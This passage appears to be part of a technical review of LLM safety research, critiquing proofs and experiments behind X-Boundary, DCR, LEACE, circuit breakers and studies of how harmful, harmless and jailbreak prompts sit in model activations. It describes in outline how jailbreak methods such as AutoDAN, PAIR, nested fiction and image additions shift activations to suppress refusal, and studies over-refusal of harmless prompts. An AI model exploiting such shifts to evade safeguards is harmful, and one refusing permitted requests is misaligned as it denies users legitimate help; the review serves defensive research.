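$R$ is the error rate on new examples. $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the $m$ training examples that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by a margin of at most $\gamma$. $\mathrm{Lip}_c$ measures how steeply the margin can change as an activation changes, and $\mathrm{Var}_{m_c}$ measures the spread of the $m_c$ examples in class $c$. The bound is low when each class is compact and the classifier separates the classes by a wide margin without the margin changing steeply.

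Boundary-safe prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, make harmful and safe activations difficult to separate. Chuang and colleagues proved that if a classifier's scores have steepness at most $L$ and separate two classes by a margin of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, the distance between the classes is at least $\gamma/L$. If harmless questions about methamphetamine lie half as far from harmful ones as questions about cooking do, the classifier may have to be twice as steep to keep the same margin. The error bound also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, but people who write jailbreaks look for prompts outside that distribution.

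### Room to turn, and the cost of turning

The cosine similarity between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For Llama-3-8B this is 1/64, so two random directions are typically within about a degree of orthogonal. The probability that their cosine exceeds 0.1 in absolute value is at most $2e^{-d(0.1)^2/2}$, or about one in 400 million for this model.

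An erase loss near 0 is therefore weak evidence of a carefully chosen destination, since replacing each harmful activation with random noise would give almost the same loss. That replacement would also usually move the harmful activation away from its safe neighbours. If the original harmful and safe arrows have a cosine similarity of $c$, an arrow perpendicular to the harmful one has a similarity of at most $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ with the safe one. For the arrows 20 degrees apart in the earlier example, $c$ is 0.94 and the limit is 0.34.

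A simplified case shows what it costs to move the harmful arrow and hold the safe one with the same weights. Let $u$ and $v$ be harmful and safe arrows of length 1, and suppose that training adds a single matrix $M$ to one layer, so that each arrow $x$ becomes $x+Mx$. Turning $u$ by a right angle without changing its length means moving it a distance of $\sqrt2$. Holding $v$ still means $Mv=0$. Then

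$$Mu=M(u-cv),\qquad \|u-cv\|=\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

so $M$ has to stretch some direction by at least $\sqrt2/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. That is 1.4 when the arrows start at right angles, 4.1 when their similarity is 0.94, and 10 when it is 0.99. A matrix of rank one can do this, so LoRA's low rank isn't what prevents it.

The stretching also affects other prompts. Suppose a harmless prompt outside the retain set has an activation that differs from $v$ by 0.1 in the direction of $u-cv$. When the harmful and safe activations have a similarity of 0.94, that activation moves by 0.41, compared with 0.14 if they were at right angles. Protecting one harmless example exactly can therefore increase the disturbance to examples around it. A real model has many nonlinear layers and could separate harmful from safe activations in one layer before erasing in the next, so the formula doesn't limit what erasure can achieve.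 But it explains why the choice of boundary-safe examples in the retain set should matter so much.

### X-Boundary's proposition

Xiaoya Lu and colleagues offer a proof of their own for X-Boundary. It concerns how fast the model learns, and it uses the measure of spread that appears in the error bound above, called $k$-variance. To compute it, draw two random samples of $k$ activations, find the cheapest way to move the points of one sample onto those of the other, and average that cost over many draws:

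$$\mathrm{Var}_k(\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\mu_S,\mu_{\tilde S})\big]$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, because it resembles the work of turning one pile of earth into another. A distribution is $(n,\Delta)$-clusterable if it fits inside $n$ balls of radius at most $\Delta$. The X-Boundary preprint's Proposition 1 is that for such a distribution, and for all sample sizes $m\le n(2\Delta)^{-2}$,

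$$\mathrm{Var}_m<48\Delta$$

Xiaoya Lu and colleagues conclude that X-Boundary, by producing tighter clusters, makes the model learn faster.

The proof starts from a correct result. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, studied how quickly a sample comes to resemble the distribution it comes from. In $d$ dimensions the distance generally shrinks like $m^{-1/d}$, so with 4,096 dimensions halving it would take $2^{4096}$ times as many samples. For clusterable distributions they proved that the average distance is at most $12\sqrt{n/m}$, as long as $m\le n(2\Delta)^{-2}$. At that rate, four times as many samples halve the bound. Comparing two samples with each other doubles the constant to 24, which is where Chuang and colleagues stop. The preprint continues for one more step:

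$$\mathrm{Var}_m\le 24\sqrt{\frac nm}<48\Delta$$

The second inequality is reversed. If $m\le n/(4\Delta^2)$, then $n/m\ge 4\Delta^2$, so $24\sqrt{n/m}\ge 48\Delta$, with equality only at the largest sample size allowed.

The proposition is also false. For two equally likely clusters of radius 0.001, about one unit apart, $48\Delta$ is 0.048. When each of the two samples has one point, the points fall in different clusters half the time, so the $k$-variance is about 0.5. With 100 points per sample it is still about 0.056, because one sample usually has a few more points in the left-hand cluster than the other. Shrinking the clusters doesn't remove this imbalance. In the abstract of the EMNLP version, Lu and colleagues still claim a theoretical proof that X-Boundary speeds up convergence.

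A corrected proposition would give cluster size a smaller role. Weed and Bach show that tighter clusters extend the range of sample sizes over which the fast rate holds, but $\Delta$ doesn't appear in their bound, $12\sqrt{n/m}$. They also scale the space to have a diameter of at most 1, so the $k$-variance can never exceed 1. The doubled bound, $24\sqrt{n/m}$, is therefore informative only with more than 576 samples per cluster. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) has a sharper version that includes the diameter $D$ of the space. When doubled, it becomes $3D\sqrt{n/m}$, which is informative from about nine samples per cluster.

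None of these results would establish an exact boundary between harmful and safe activations. The definition of clusterable ignores labels, so a single tight ball could contain a mix of harmful and boundary-safe activations. The rates also describe what happens as the number of samples grows, not the number of training steps. X-Boundary also has no clustering term.

Xiaoya Lu and colleagues found that training loss fell faster with X-Boundary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a loss of 0.1 26.47% faster than without it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Chat reached a loss of 0.55 18.29% faster. But they tested only two models, with a different threshold for each, and the weights on the loss terms change at every step, so a fall in the total loss partly reflects the weight schedule. In the published runs, circuit breakers and X-Boundary trained for the same number of steps on both models. On Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, circuit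 breakers trained for 360 steps and X-Boundary for 260. Xiaoya Lu and colleagues also cite the proposition to explain why X-Boundary works better than circuit breakers on reasoning models, but the proposition cannot support that explanation.

### Why refusals spread to similar prompts

A more useful line of theory concerns how training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Yuxiao Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than X-Boundary, uses it to explain over-refusal and to design a remedy called DCR (Discernment via Contrastive Refinement). DCR separates the activations of harmful and boundary-safe prompts before the model learns to refuse, without erasing either, in the hope that the model will then refuse only the harmful ones.

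When a model is trained to refuse a harmful prompt, how far refusal spreads to another prompt depends on the dot product of the two prompts' gradients. A gradient is the list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's output. For example, in a model with two weights, the gradient of the tendency to refuse might be (3,4) on a harmful prompt and (4,3) on a boundary-safe one. If a training step that encourages refusal of the harmful prompt changes the weights by 0.01 times (3,4), the tendency to refuse rises by 0.25 on the harmful prompt and by 0.24 on the boundary-safe one. It doesn't change on a prompt whose gradient is (4,−3), because the dot product of (4,−3) and (3,4) is zero.

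A language model has one output score for every token in its vocabulary, so the dot product becomes a matrix:

$$K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Here $z$ stands for the output scores and $\theta$ for the weights. This matrix is the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ with answer $y$,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

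$G$ is the error on the training example, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Yuxiao Lu and colleagues apply this only to the first token of the answer, which fits the finding that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins.

They tracked the effect on three prompts while training Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse. The prompts asked what happens when a hurricane forms, how to eliminate jobs at a company, and what the process is for "terminating people I don't like". The probability of refusal rose and fell together for the prompts about eliminating jobs and terminating people. Even for the hurricane question, it reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

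#### The bound

DCR trains on activations, while the kernel depends on gradients, so Yuxiao Lu and colleagues need a link between the two. Their Proposition 1 offers one. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations of two prompts at layer $\ell$. If the layers after $\ell$ are frozen, then

$$\|K(x',x)\|_F\le c_\ell\,h'^{\top}Q_\ell\,h+\text{a small remainder}$$

The left side is the overall size of the kernel. The matrix $Q_\ell$ weights some directions in activation space more than others. Lowering the weighted similarity between a harmful and a boundary-safe activation should then shrink the kernel and reduce the spread of refusal.

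The proposition rests on four assumptions:

- The layers after $\ell$ amplify a change in the activation by no more than a fixed amount.
- The gradient of the activation with respect to the earlier weights is roughly a linear function of the activation itself.
- The later layers stay frozen or barely change during the contrastive stage.
- The gradients with respect to the later layers' weights are bounded.

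Even if these assumptions hold, the proof fails. It correctly bounds the kernel by a product of two gradient sizes, but then replaces that product with the similarity $h'^{\top}Q_\ell h$, which is never larger and usually smaller. If $Q_\ell$ is the identity matrix, $h=(5,0)$ and $h'=(3,4)$, the product of their lengths is 25 and their dot product is 15, so the replacement would be valid only if 25 were at most 15. When two activations point in opposite directions, the right side of the bound, apart from the remainder, is negative, but the size of a matrix can't be negative. In this example, the valid bound depends only on the activations' lengths, so it doesn't change when training rotates them.

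The frozen layers are another weak point. Yuxiao Lu and colleagues freeze them while separating the activations, but the kernel that matters is the one during the refusal training that follows, when they don't require the layers to stay frozen. Weights in the later layers can then also spread refusal, through terms that the simplified bound omits.

Their circle loss uses ordinary cosine similarity. With their margin of 0.25, it pushes a harmful and a boundary-safe activation apart until their similarity is below 0.25, and pulls two activations of the same kind together until theirs is above 0.75. Lowering the ordinary similarity may not lower the similarity weighted by $Q_\ell$. For example, (1,1) and (1,−1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0, but their weighted similarity is 0.98 if the second coordinate has a hundredth of the weight of the first. Any strongly uneven weighting can have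 this effect, though they argue that only a "highly pathological" $Q_\ell$ would.

#### The kernel measurements

With the proof in doubt, the case for DCR depends on experiments. Yuxiao Lu and colleagues took 25 harmful and 25 boundary-safe prompts from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary prompts, and estimated the kernel between them. The full kernel takes too much compute for models of this size, so they used only the most probable tokens and took gradients for a subset of the weights, such as the last few layers. They then divided the result by the kernel of one prompt with itself.

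During ordinary refusal training, the kernel between harmful and boundary-safe prompts stayed high. After the contrastive stage it was substantially lower, while the values for other pairs changed little. This matches the theory's requirement, but all 250 harmless XSTest prompts were in the contrastive training set, so the measurement doesn't show that the kernel falls for new boundary-safe prompts. If the gradients came from the last few layers, the measurement also covers the part of the kernel that the frozen-layer bound omits.

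Kernel values were also higher between boundary-safe and ordinary prompts than among ordinary prompts, both before and after the contrastive stage. Yuxiao Lu and colleagues suggest this comes from pretraining but do not explain it further.

#### Over-refusal with DCR

The contrastive stage used the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful ones from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released. It took less than a minute per model. Refusal training then used 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 other harmful prompts paired with refusals. One comparison model had only the refusal training. Another had the XSTest prompts added to its refusal training as ordinary examples. This second model is the fairest comparison because it was trained on the same harmless prompts as the DCR model.

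Every column but the last gives over-refusal rates, where lower is better. The last column, where higher is better, gives the share of responses that Llama Guard judged safe, averaged over five collections with 938 harmful prompts in total. CoCoNot is another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses |
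|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal training | 27% | 12% | 28% | 25% | 25% | 72% |
| with XSTest added | 25% | 10% | 31% | 24% | 25% | 77% |
| with DCR | 2% | 2% | 17% | 14% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training | 34% | 13% | 66% | 13% | 20% | 95% |
| with XSTest added | 26% | 11% | 47% | 15% | 17% | 95% |
| with DCR | 7% | 4% | 29% | 6% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 21% | 6% | 41% | 11% | 15% | 93% |
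| with XSTest added | 16% | 4% | 41% | 13% | 15% | 91% |
| with DCR | 7% | 1% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 91% |

The XSTest column can be set aside because it measures performance on training prompts, but the other four columns are better evidence. On Llama-3-8B, DCR cut over-refusal on OR-Bench from 41% to 15%, while adding the same XSTest prompts to ordinary training made no difference. These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, but DCR also did much better than plain refusal training when Yuxiao Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 judge the Qwen2.5-1.5B answers. Their figures aren't entirely consistent, since a later table gives 7% instead of 17% on OR-Bench for what appears to be the same Qwen2.5-1.5B model.

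The harmful and harmless prompts in the contrastive stage came from different collections, so the model could have learned to tell handwritten test questions from HH-RLHF conversations. Cover's theorem makes this a serious possibility, because 750 prompts are few enough to separate into almost any two groups. The improvement on the other four tests suggests that the model learned something more general than this difference. Using 250 harmful prompts instead of 500 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 15%.

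Two methods that steer activations while the model runs, SCANS and Surgical, did about as well as DCR on some benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-7B, Surgical matched DCR on XSTest, CoCoNot and OR-Bench and did slightly better on OKTest. But a GPT-4o-mini judge chose Surgical's answers over those of the plain refusal-trained model only 35.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for DCR. Yuxiao Lu and colleagues argue that steering is unreliable because harmful and harmless activations don't separate well. As evidence, they grouped the activations of XSTest prompts using k-means, which doesn't use labels, and found that the groups matched the harmful and harmless prompts less than 76% of the time at every layer. But k-means may have grouped the prompts by subject or style, and a probe trained on labels might still find a boundary.

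DCR reduced general ability on Llama-3-8B, where accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another science test. On Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. Training longer did more damage. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, going from three passes through the contrastive data to five lowered the share of answers that the judge preferred from 51.8% to 44.3%. Some damage is unsurprising because the contrastive stage has no retain loss on activations, only a lightly weighted term for ordinary text prediction.

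These results support the idea that separating activations first can limit how far refusal spreads. They don't show that the kernel is the reason, because Yuxiao Lu and colleagues didn't check whether the prompts with the largest fall in the kernel were also the ones the model stopped refusing.

### Exact erasure of a linear concept

For one narrow kind of erasure, a complete proof exists. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* (2023), remove a labelled concept from activations so that no linear probe can recover it. They proved that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

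$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x])$$

$W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction they occupy, $P$ projects onto the directions that then correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a label with two values, such as harmful and harmless, LEACE removes only one direction.

Suppose harmful activations average (5,0), boundary-safe ones average (4,3), the two are equally common, and each kind spreads equally in all directions around its average. LEACE moves both averages to (4.5,1.5) and removes all variation along the line between the original averages. A linear probe trained on the result cannot achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations, whether the loss is cross-entropy or any other convex measure.

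LEACE, applied to the label "harmful", would bring harmful and safe activations together and remove a distinction that the model may need to refuse. X-Boundary and DCR aim to move the two kinds of activations apart instead. In LEACE, "erasure" means removing information about a label, while in circuit breakers it means trying to make the activations behind a harmful answer unusable.

The guarantee also covers only linear probes, and the later layers of a language model are not linear. Suppose that, along some direction, harmless activations all sit at 0 and harmful ones are split evenly between −1 and 1. Both kinds average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ outputs 0 for every harmless activation and 1 for every harmful one, and later layers can use that difference. LEACE also makes the averages exactly equal only on the data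 used to fit it, and a new jailbreak may produce activations with a different average. Even if no probe, linear or not, could read the label, the model could still write a harmful recipe, because it can produce the steps without representing that they are harmful.

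## What measurements of activations show

Researchers have got conflicting results when measuring where harmful and harmless prompts lie in the activations of real models. One group told the two apart with about 99% accuracy, while another found no straight boundary between them in most layers. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the prompts, the token and layer examined, and the method used to look for a boundary.

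### Plainly harmful and plainly safe prompts

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) took harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 rewrite each as a safe one. For example, "How to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". They drew 400 samples, held out 30% for testing, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in every layer of five Llama and Vicuna models (Vicuna is fine-tuned from Llama). On each layer they trained three probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. One was linear, one used the centres of the two classes, and one used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. From about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, all three classified close to 99% of the held-out prompts correctly.

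The probes had not seen those prompts, so this is much better evidence than separating a training set, which is easy in high dimensions. But these prompts are easy to tell apart. The safe rewrites share a subject with the harmful requests, but "how to protect personal information" doesn't sound dangerous, and a model would rarely refuse it. A question about the harmful effects of methamphetamine is a harder test because it sounds dangerous even though it is safe.

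He and colleagues then ran the probes on jailbreaks from seven methods, after checking by hand that they worked. In the first ten or so layers, the probes classified most of them as safe, though the probes are also less accurate there. In the last ten layers of Llama-2-7B, the results differed by method. Prompts that disguise the request as a coding or table-filling task, or bury it in nested fiction, were still classified as safe. Prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves them with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which uses another model to refine them, were classified as harmful in the final layers, although they had also worked.

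Erasure relies on different attacks leading to similar harmful activations. The activations evidently aren't similar at the end of the prompt, but they may still become similar once the model has begun a harmful answer, which is the state that circuit breakers mainly target.

### A closed region instead of a line

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, used a far larger sample of 32,507 prompts: 20,000 ordinary instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven methods. They recorded the last token's activations in all 32 layers of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 and plotted them using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. In most layers, the harmful and ordinary prompts overlapped with no clear boundary. Jailbreak prompts were shifted away from the harmful ones, starting in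 the earliest layers and most strongly in the low and middle layers.

Gao and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to small samples, citing JailbreakLens as one example. With 100 prompts of each type, they found that a straight line separated harmful from ordinary prompts, with most jailbreaks on the ordinary side. With 5,000 harmful and ordinary prompts, the boundary was no longer straight and half the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. In another comparison, at layer 14, the jailbreaks lay between the other two groups when there were 60 prompts of each type, but on the harmful side when there were 500.

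This is a good reason to distrust plots of a few dozen prompts, but it doesn't refute the probe results. A plot shows only two dimensions out of 4,096, and groups that overlap in it can still lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane in the full space. Gao and colleagues avoided PCA on the grounds that it assumes linear separability, but PCA ignores the labels, and classical multidimensional scaling on straight-line distances gives exactly the same plot. Training a probe on their harmful and ordinary prompts and testing it on new ones would have tested linear separability directly.

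#### Testing for the region

Gao and colleagues propose that harmful activations sit inside a closed region, within which the model refuses, and that a jailbreak moves the activation out of it. To test this, they shifted the activations of harmful prompts in a random direction $\hat u$ by a distance $r$:

$$a\leftarrow a+r\,\hat u$$

Without a shift, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. Refusals fell as the distance $r$ grew, most sharply between 10 and 20 in the first layer. In deeper layers the sharpest fall came at larger distances, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the region is larger there.

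There are other explanations. Refusals were counted by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a reply that the shift has turned into nonsense counts as a successful attack. In the only example printed in full, the model complied with a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities at a shift distance of 30, refused at 80 and began a slide presentation at 100. Activation vectors also tend to be longer in deeper layers, so a shift of the same size disturbs them proportionally less.

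They also drew a ball around 80% of the harmful activations in each layer and found fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks inside it. They did not do the same count for harmless prompts. If the two groups overlap as much as the projections suggest, many harmless prompts may also be inside the ball, and it would not separate harmful from safe.

#### The defence built on it

Their defence, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), pulls outlying activations back while the model runs. It changes a coordinate $x$ to

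$$x'=\mu+\alpha\tanh\big(\beta(x-\mu)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is an average computed from harmful prompts, so the result always lies within $\alpha$ of $\mu$. An automatic search chose which layers to treat, along with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the share of coordinates to change. It mostly picked low and middle layers, such as 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B.

With ABD, every jailbreak activation fell inside the ball, whichever method had produced the prompt, but Vicuna did not refuse every attack. On the full AdvBench collection, it refused between 91.5% and 99.7% of the attacks from five methods, but only 20.8% of those from AutoDAN, up from 2.5% without the defence. An activation inside the ball can therefore still lead to an answer, so the ball does not exactly match the region where the model refuses.

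The abstract gives an average defence rate of over 98%, but the average in the AdvBench test was 86.5%, even including prompts that contained no attack. In a smaller test of 50 harmful behaviours, Vicuna-7B with ABD refused 76% of PAIR attacks and 58% of DeepInception attacks, which use nested fiction. Llama-2-7B with ABD refused between 92% and 100% of each type of attack, though it already refused 98% of AutoDAN attacks without ABD. ABD did little harm to ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini scored Vicuna's answers to 1,000 general instructions at 3.33 out of 5 with ABD and 3.28 without.

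### Harmless prompts that models refuse

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective of Safety*, compared OR-Bench's hard set of about 1,000 prompts with plainly harmless and plainly harmful ones. They applied PCA to the last token's activation in the last layer of several chat models. The prompts formed three clusters, and the over-refused prompts often lay close to the border between the harmless and harmful clusters.

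They then used this geometry in a method called RASS to find more such prompts. They had a model rewrite harmful seed prompts as harmless ones and took 120 rewrites per language that several models refused. They averaged the difference between these rewrites and harmful prompts to get a vector $v$. For each remaining rewrite, they computed the cosine similarity between $v$ and the vector from the harmful seed to the rewrite, and kept the 100 highest-scoring rewrites in each category and language. The result, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages.

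| Model | Refusals in the full English pool | Refusals in English MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |

The position of a harmless prompt therefore predicts whether the model will refuse it fairly well in Llama-2, but very poorly in the smallest DeepSeek model. Refusal also varied by language, and Llama-2-7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts but 1% of the Italian ones. Because $v$ points towards prompts that models had refused, the score measures resemblance to those prompts rather than actual harmfulness. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes linear separability.

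Using the location of difficult prompts to choose training data did little to reduce over-refusal. Direct preference optimisation on prompts chosen by RASS lowered Llama-2's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench set from 76.5% to 73.8%, while training on randomly chosen prompts lowered it to 75.1%. For Qwen2.5, the rate fell from 52.3% to 49.5% with RASS and to 50.8% with random prompts.

Pan and colleagues also found that many of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts lie close to plainly harmless ones and that models rarely refuse them. Lu and colleagues sampled X-Boundary's boundary-safe training prompts from OR-Bench, so many of those prompts may not have been near the boundary.

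### Harm and refusal at different tokens

All the measurements so far come from the last token of the input, which in a chat model is normally part of the formatting after the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* showed that, at this token, activations for harmful requests that a model answers lie near those for harmless requests it answers, so activations there may not mainly reflect harm.

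Zhao and colleagues also found that harmless requests the model refused lay near other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but near refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt. They repeated the measurement at each formatting token and at the last three tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where both refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model. The harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

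The clusters in JailbreakLens and RASS may partly reflect whether the model is refusing or answering. JailbreakLens translated the directions its three probes had learned into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. Two of the probes gave words such as "Sure" and "certain" on the safe side, and "cannot" and "Sorry" on the harmful side. JailbreakLens took this as confirmation that the probes had found a concept of safety, but models begin answers and refusals with these words. The third, a linear probe, was slightly more accurate than the other two but gave mostly unrelated fragments.

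Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied last-token activations in three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They compared harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered (jailbreaks). At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first PCA direction separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refusals from jailbreaks. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

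Wei and colleagues added images to harmful requests while keeping the harmful text intact, and many of the jailbroken replies still contained safety warnings. Earlier researchers had concluded that adding an image makes a model fail to recognise harm, but they had moved the harmful part of the request into the image. For example, they changed "Demonstrate how to hack into personal devices" to "Demonstrate how to perform this activity" and added a picture of hacking. Wei and colleagues point out that pictures convey ideas such as fraud poorly, and that the rewording could itself have caused the jailbreak.

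To isolate the effect of the image, they took the unit vector $d$ from the average refused activation to the average jailbroken one, and measured how far adding the image moved an activation along it:

$$s=\big(h(\text{image, text})-h(\text{text})\big)\cdot d$$

The ratio of $s$ to the length of the whole shift was usually above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. Pushing the activations of refused inputs along $d$ turned 67.7% to 80.1% of the refusals into jailbreaks, so the direction affects behaviour.

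The defence subtracts this component whenever the ratio exceeds 0.2. On one set of openly harmful requests, it cut LLaVA's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%, and the model's score on science questions stayed at 64.0. When only the image was harmful, the attack success rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. The harmless inputs in the shift measurement came from ordinary visual tests, so a harmless question about a picture of drugs or weapons might produce a larger shift.

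#### What this means for X-Boundary's separation loss

X-Boundary's separation loss pushes refusals away from boundary-safe answers, which could reduce over-refusal without making the model better at recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, the activations for over-refused prompts already lay with those for harmless prompts. The error appeared later, when the model settled on refusing, and a loss that separates refusing from answering acts on that stage.

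For the same reason, a wider gap between answers and refusals should do little against a jailbreak that suppresses refusal. *HARC* reports that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts its answer. The activations for a harmful request may then resemble those for a request the model is about to answer, so protection would have to come from the erase loss. If harmfulness directions vary by category, the erase set also needs examples from each category, whereas a separation between refusing and answering might carry over more easily across categories.

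### What a t-SNE plot can and cannot establish

The visual evidence for X-Boundary is a set of t-SNE plots (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) of activations at layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lu and colleagues recorded the activations while running harmful and boundary-safe questions, together with their answers, through the model. After refusal training, preference training, circuit breakers or gradient ascent (which makes harmful answers less probable), some boundary-safe examples appeared among the harmful ones. After X-Boundary, the two groups were clearly separated.

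For each activation $x_i$, t-SNE first turns its distances to all the others into probabilities of being its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program sets each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then averages the two directions, $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $i$, into one probability $p_{ij}$ per pair. Finally it moves the points around on a page until a similar set of probabilities $q_{ij}$, computed from their positions there, matches as well as possible, by minimising

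$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

If training multiplied every activation by ten, the distances between activations and each $\sigma_i$ would also grow tenfold, every $p_{ij}$ would stay the same, and t-SNE could draw exactly the same picture. The width of a gap on the page is therefore not a reliable measure of distance in the model, and the gaps in two plots are not comparable. The formula also penalises placing true neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points close together, so groups that touch on the page may be well separated in the layer.

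Standard t-SNE also gives no rule for placing a new prompt on an existing plot, so a plot cannot show whether a boundary will hold for new prompts. X-Boundary's plots do suggest that, after training, the plotted harmful and boundary-safe examples had few close neighbours in common. But layer 10 is one of the layers the training losses act on, so separation should be easiest to find there.

Lu and colleagues also measured angles between average activations, and t-SNE cannot distort these angles. Adding boundary-safe examples to the retain set reduced the angle between the average activations for boundary-safe answers before and after training, and the separation loss reduced it further. This supports the claim that X-Boundary disturbs safe activations less, at least on average and for prompts from the collection it trained on.

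The angle between boundary-safe answers and refusals grew, but both were responses to the same harmless OR-Bench questions. The result shows that activations for answering and refusing a harmless question moved apart, which is close to what the separation loss trains directly. It doesn't test whether erased harmful activations end up near refusals, although the loss was designed on the assumption that they do. Average activations can also be at right angles while many individual activations overlap.

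### Why the measurements conflict

| Study | Models | Token and layer | Samples | Harmless examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Five Llama and Vicuna models | End of prompt, all layers | 400 | GPT-4 rewrites of harmful requests | Three kinds of probe |
| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | End of prompt, all layers | 32,507 | Ordinary instructions | Multidimensional scaling, random shifts |
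| Pan and colleagues | Several chat models | End of prompt, last layer | About 1,000 over-refused prompts, plus harmful and harmless ones | Plainly harmless and over-refused prompts | PCA |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chat models including Llama-2 and Qwen2 | End of instruction and end of prompt, all layers | – | Answered and refused harmless prompts | Distance to clusters, steering |
| Wei and colleagues | Three vision-language models | End of prompt, all layers | – | Harmless image-and-text pairs | PCA, probes, cosine distance |
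| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Prompt with answer, layer 10 for the plots | – | Boundary-safe questions with answers | t-SNE, angles |

The 99% probe accuracy in JailbreakLens is consistent with the overlap in Gao and colleagues' projections. Training a probe uses the labels to find the direction in thousands of dimensions that best separates harmful from safe activations. Like k-means, a projection doesn't use the labels, so it may mostly show differences in the prompts' subject or format.

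Harmful and safe activations are easier to separate when the input includes the answer as well as the prompt. A recipe for methamphetamine and an account of its health effects contain different sentences, even if the two questions produce similar activations. The plots of prompts with answers may therefore show a clean gap where the prompts alone would be mixed, but a model starts moving towards a refusal while it is processing the prompt. The choice of layer can also reverse a result. For example, some PAIR jailbreaks look safe in an early layer of Llama-2-7B and harmful in a late one.

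A straight boundary and a closed one may also both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If all the harmless prompts lie on one side of the harmful region, a hyperplane can separate them from it. The boundary has to be closed only if they surround the region. Gao and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of boundary on new prompts, so their evidence doesn't show which one separates the prompts better.

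### Length and other shortcuts

Two groups can also look well separated for reasons unrelated to harm. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) give a clear example in *PsychoPass*, using 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four models. They turned each message into a vector with separate text encoders, not with the activations of the model under attack, and treated each conversation as a path through the vector space. Simple classifiers predicted from the shape of the path whether the attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

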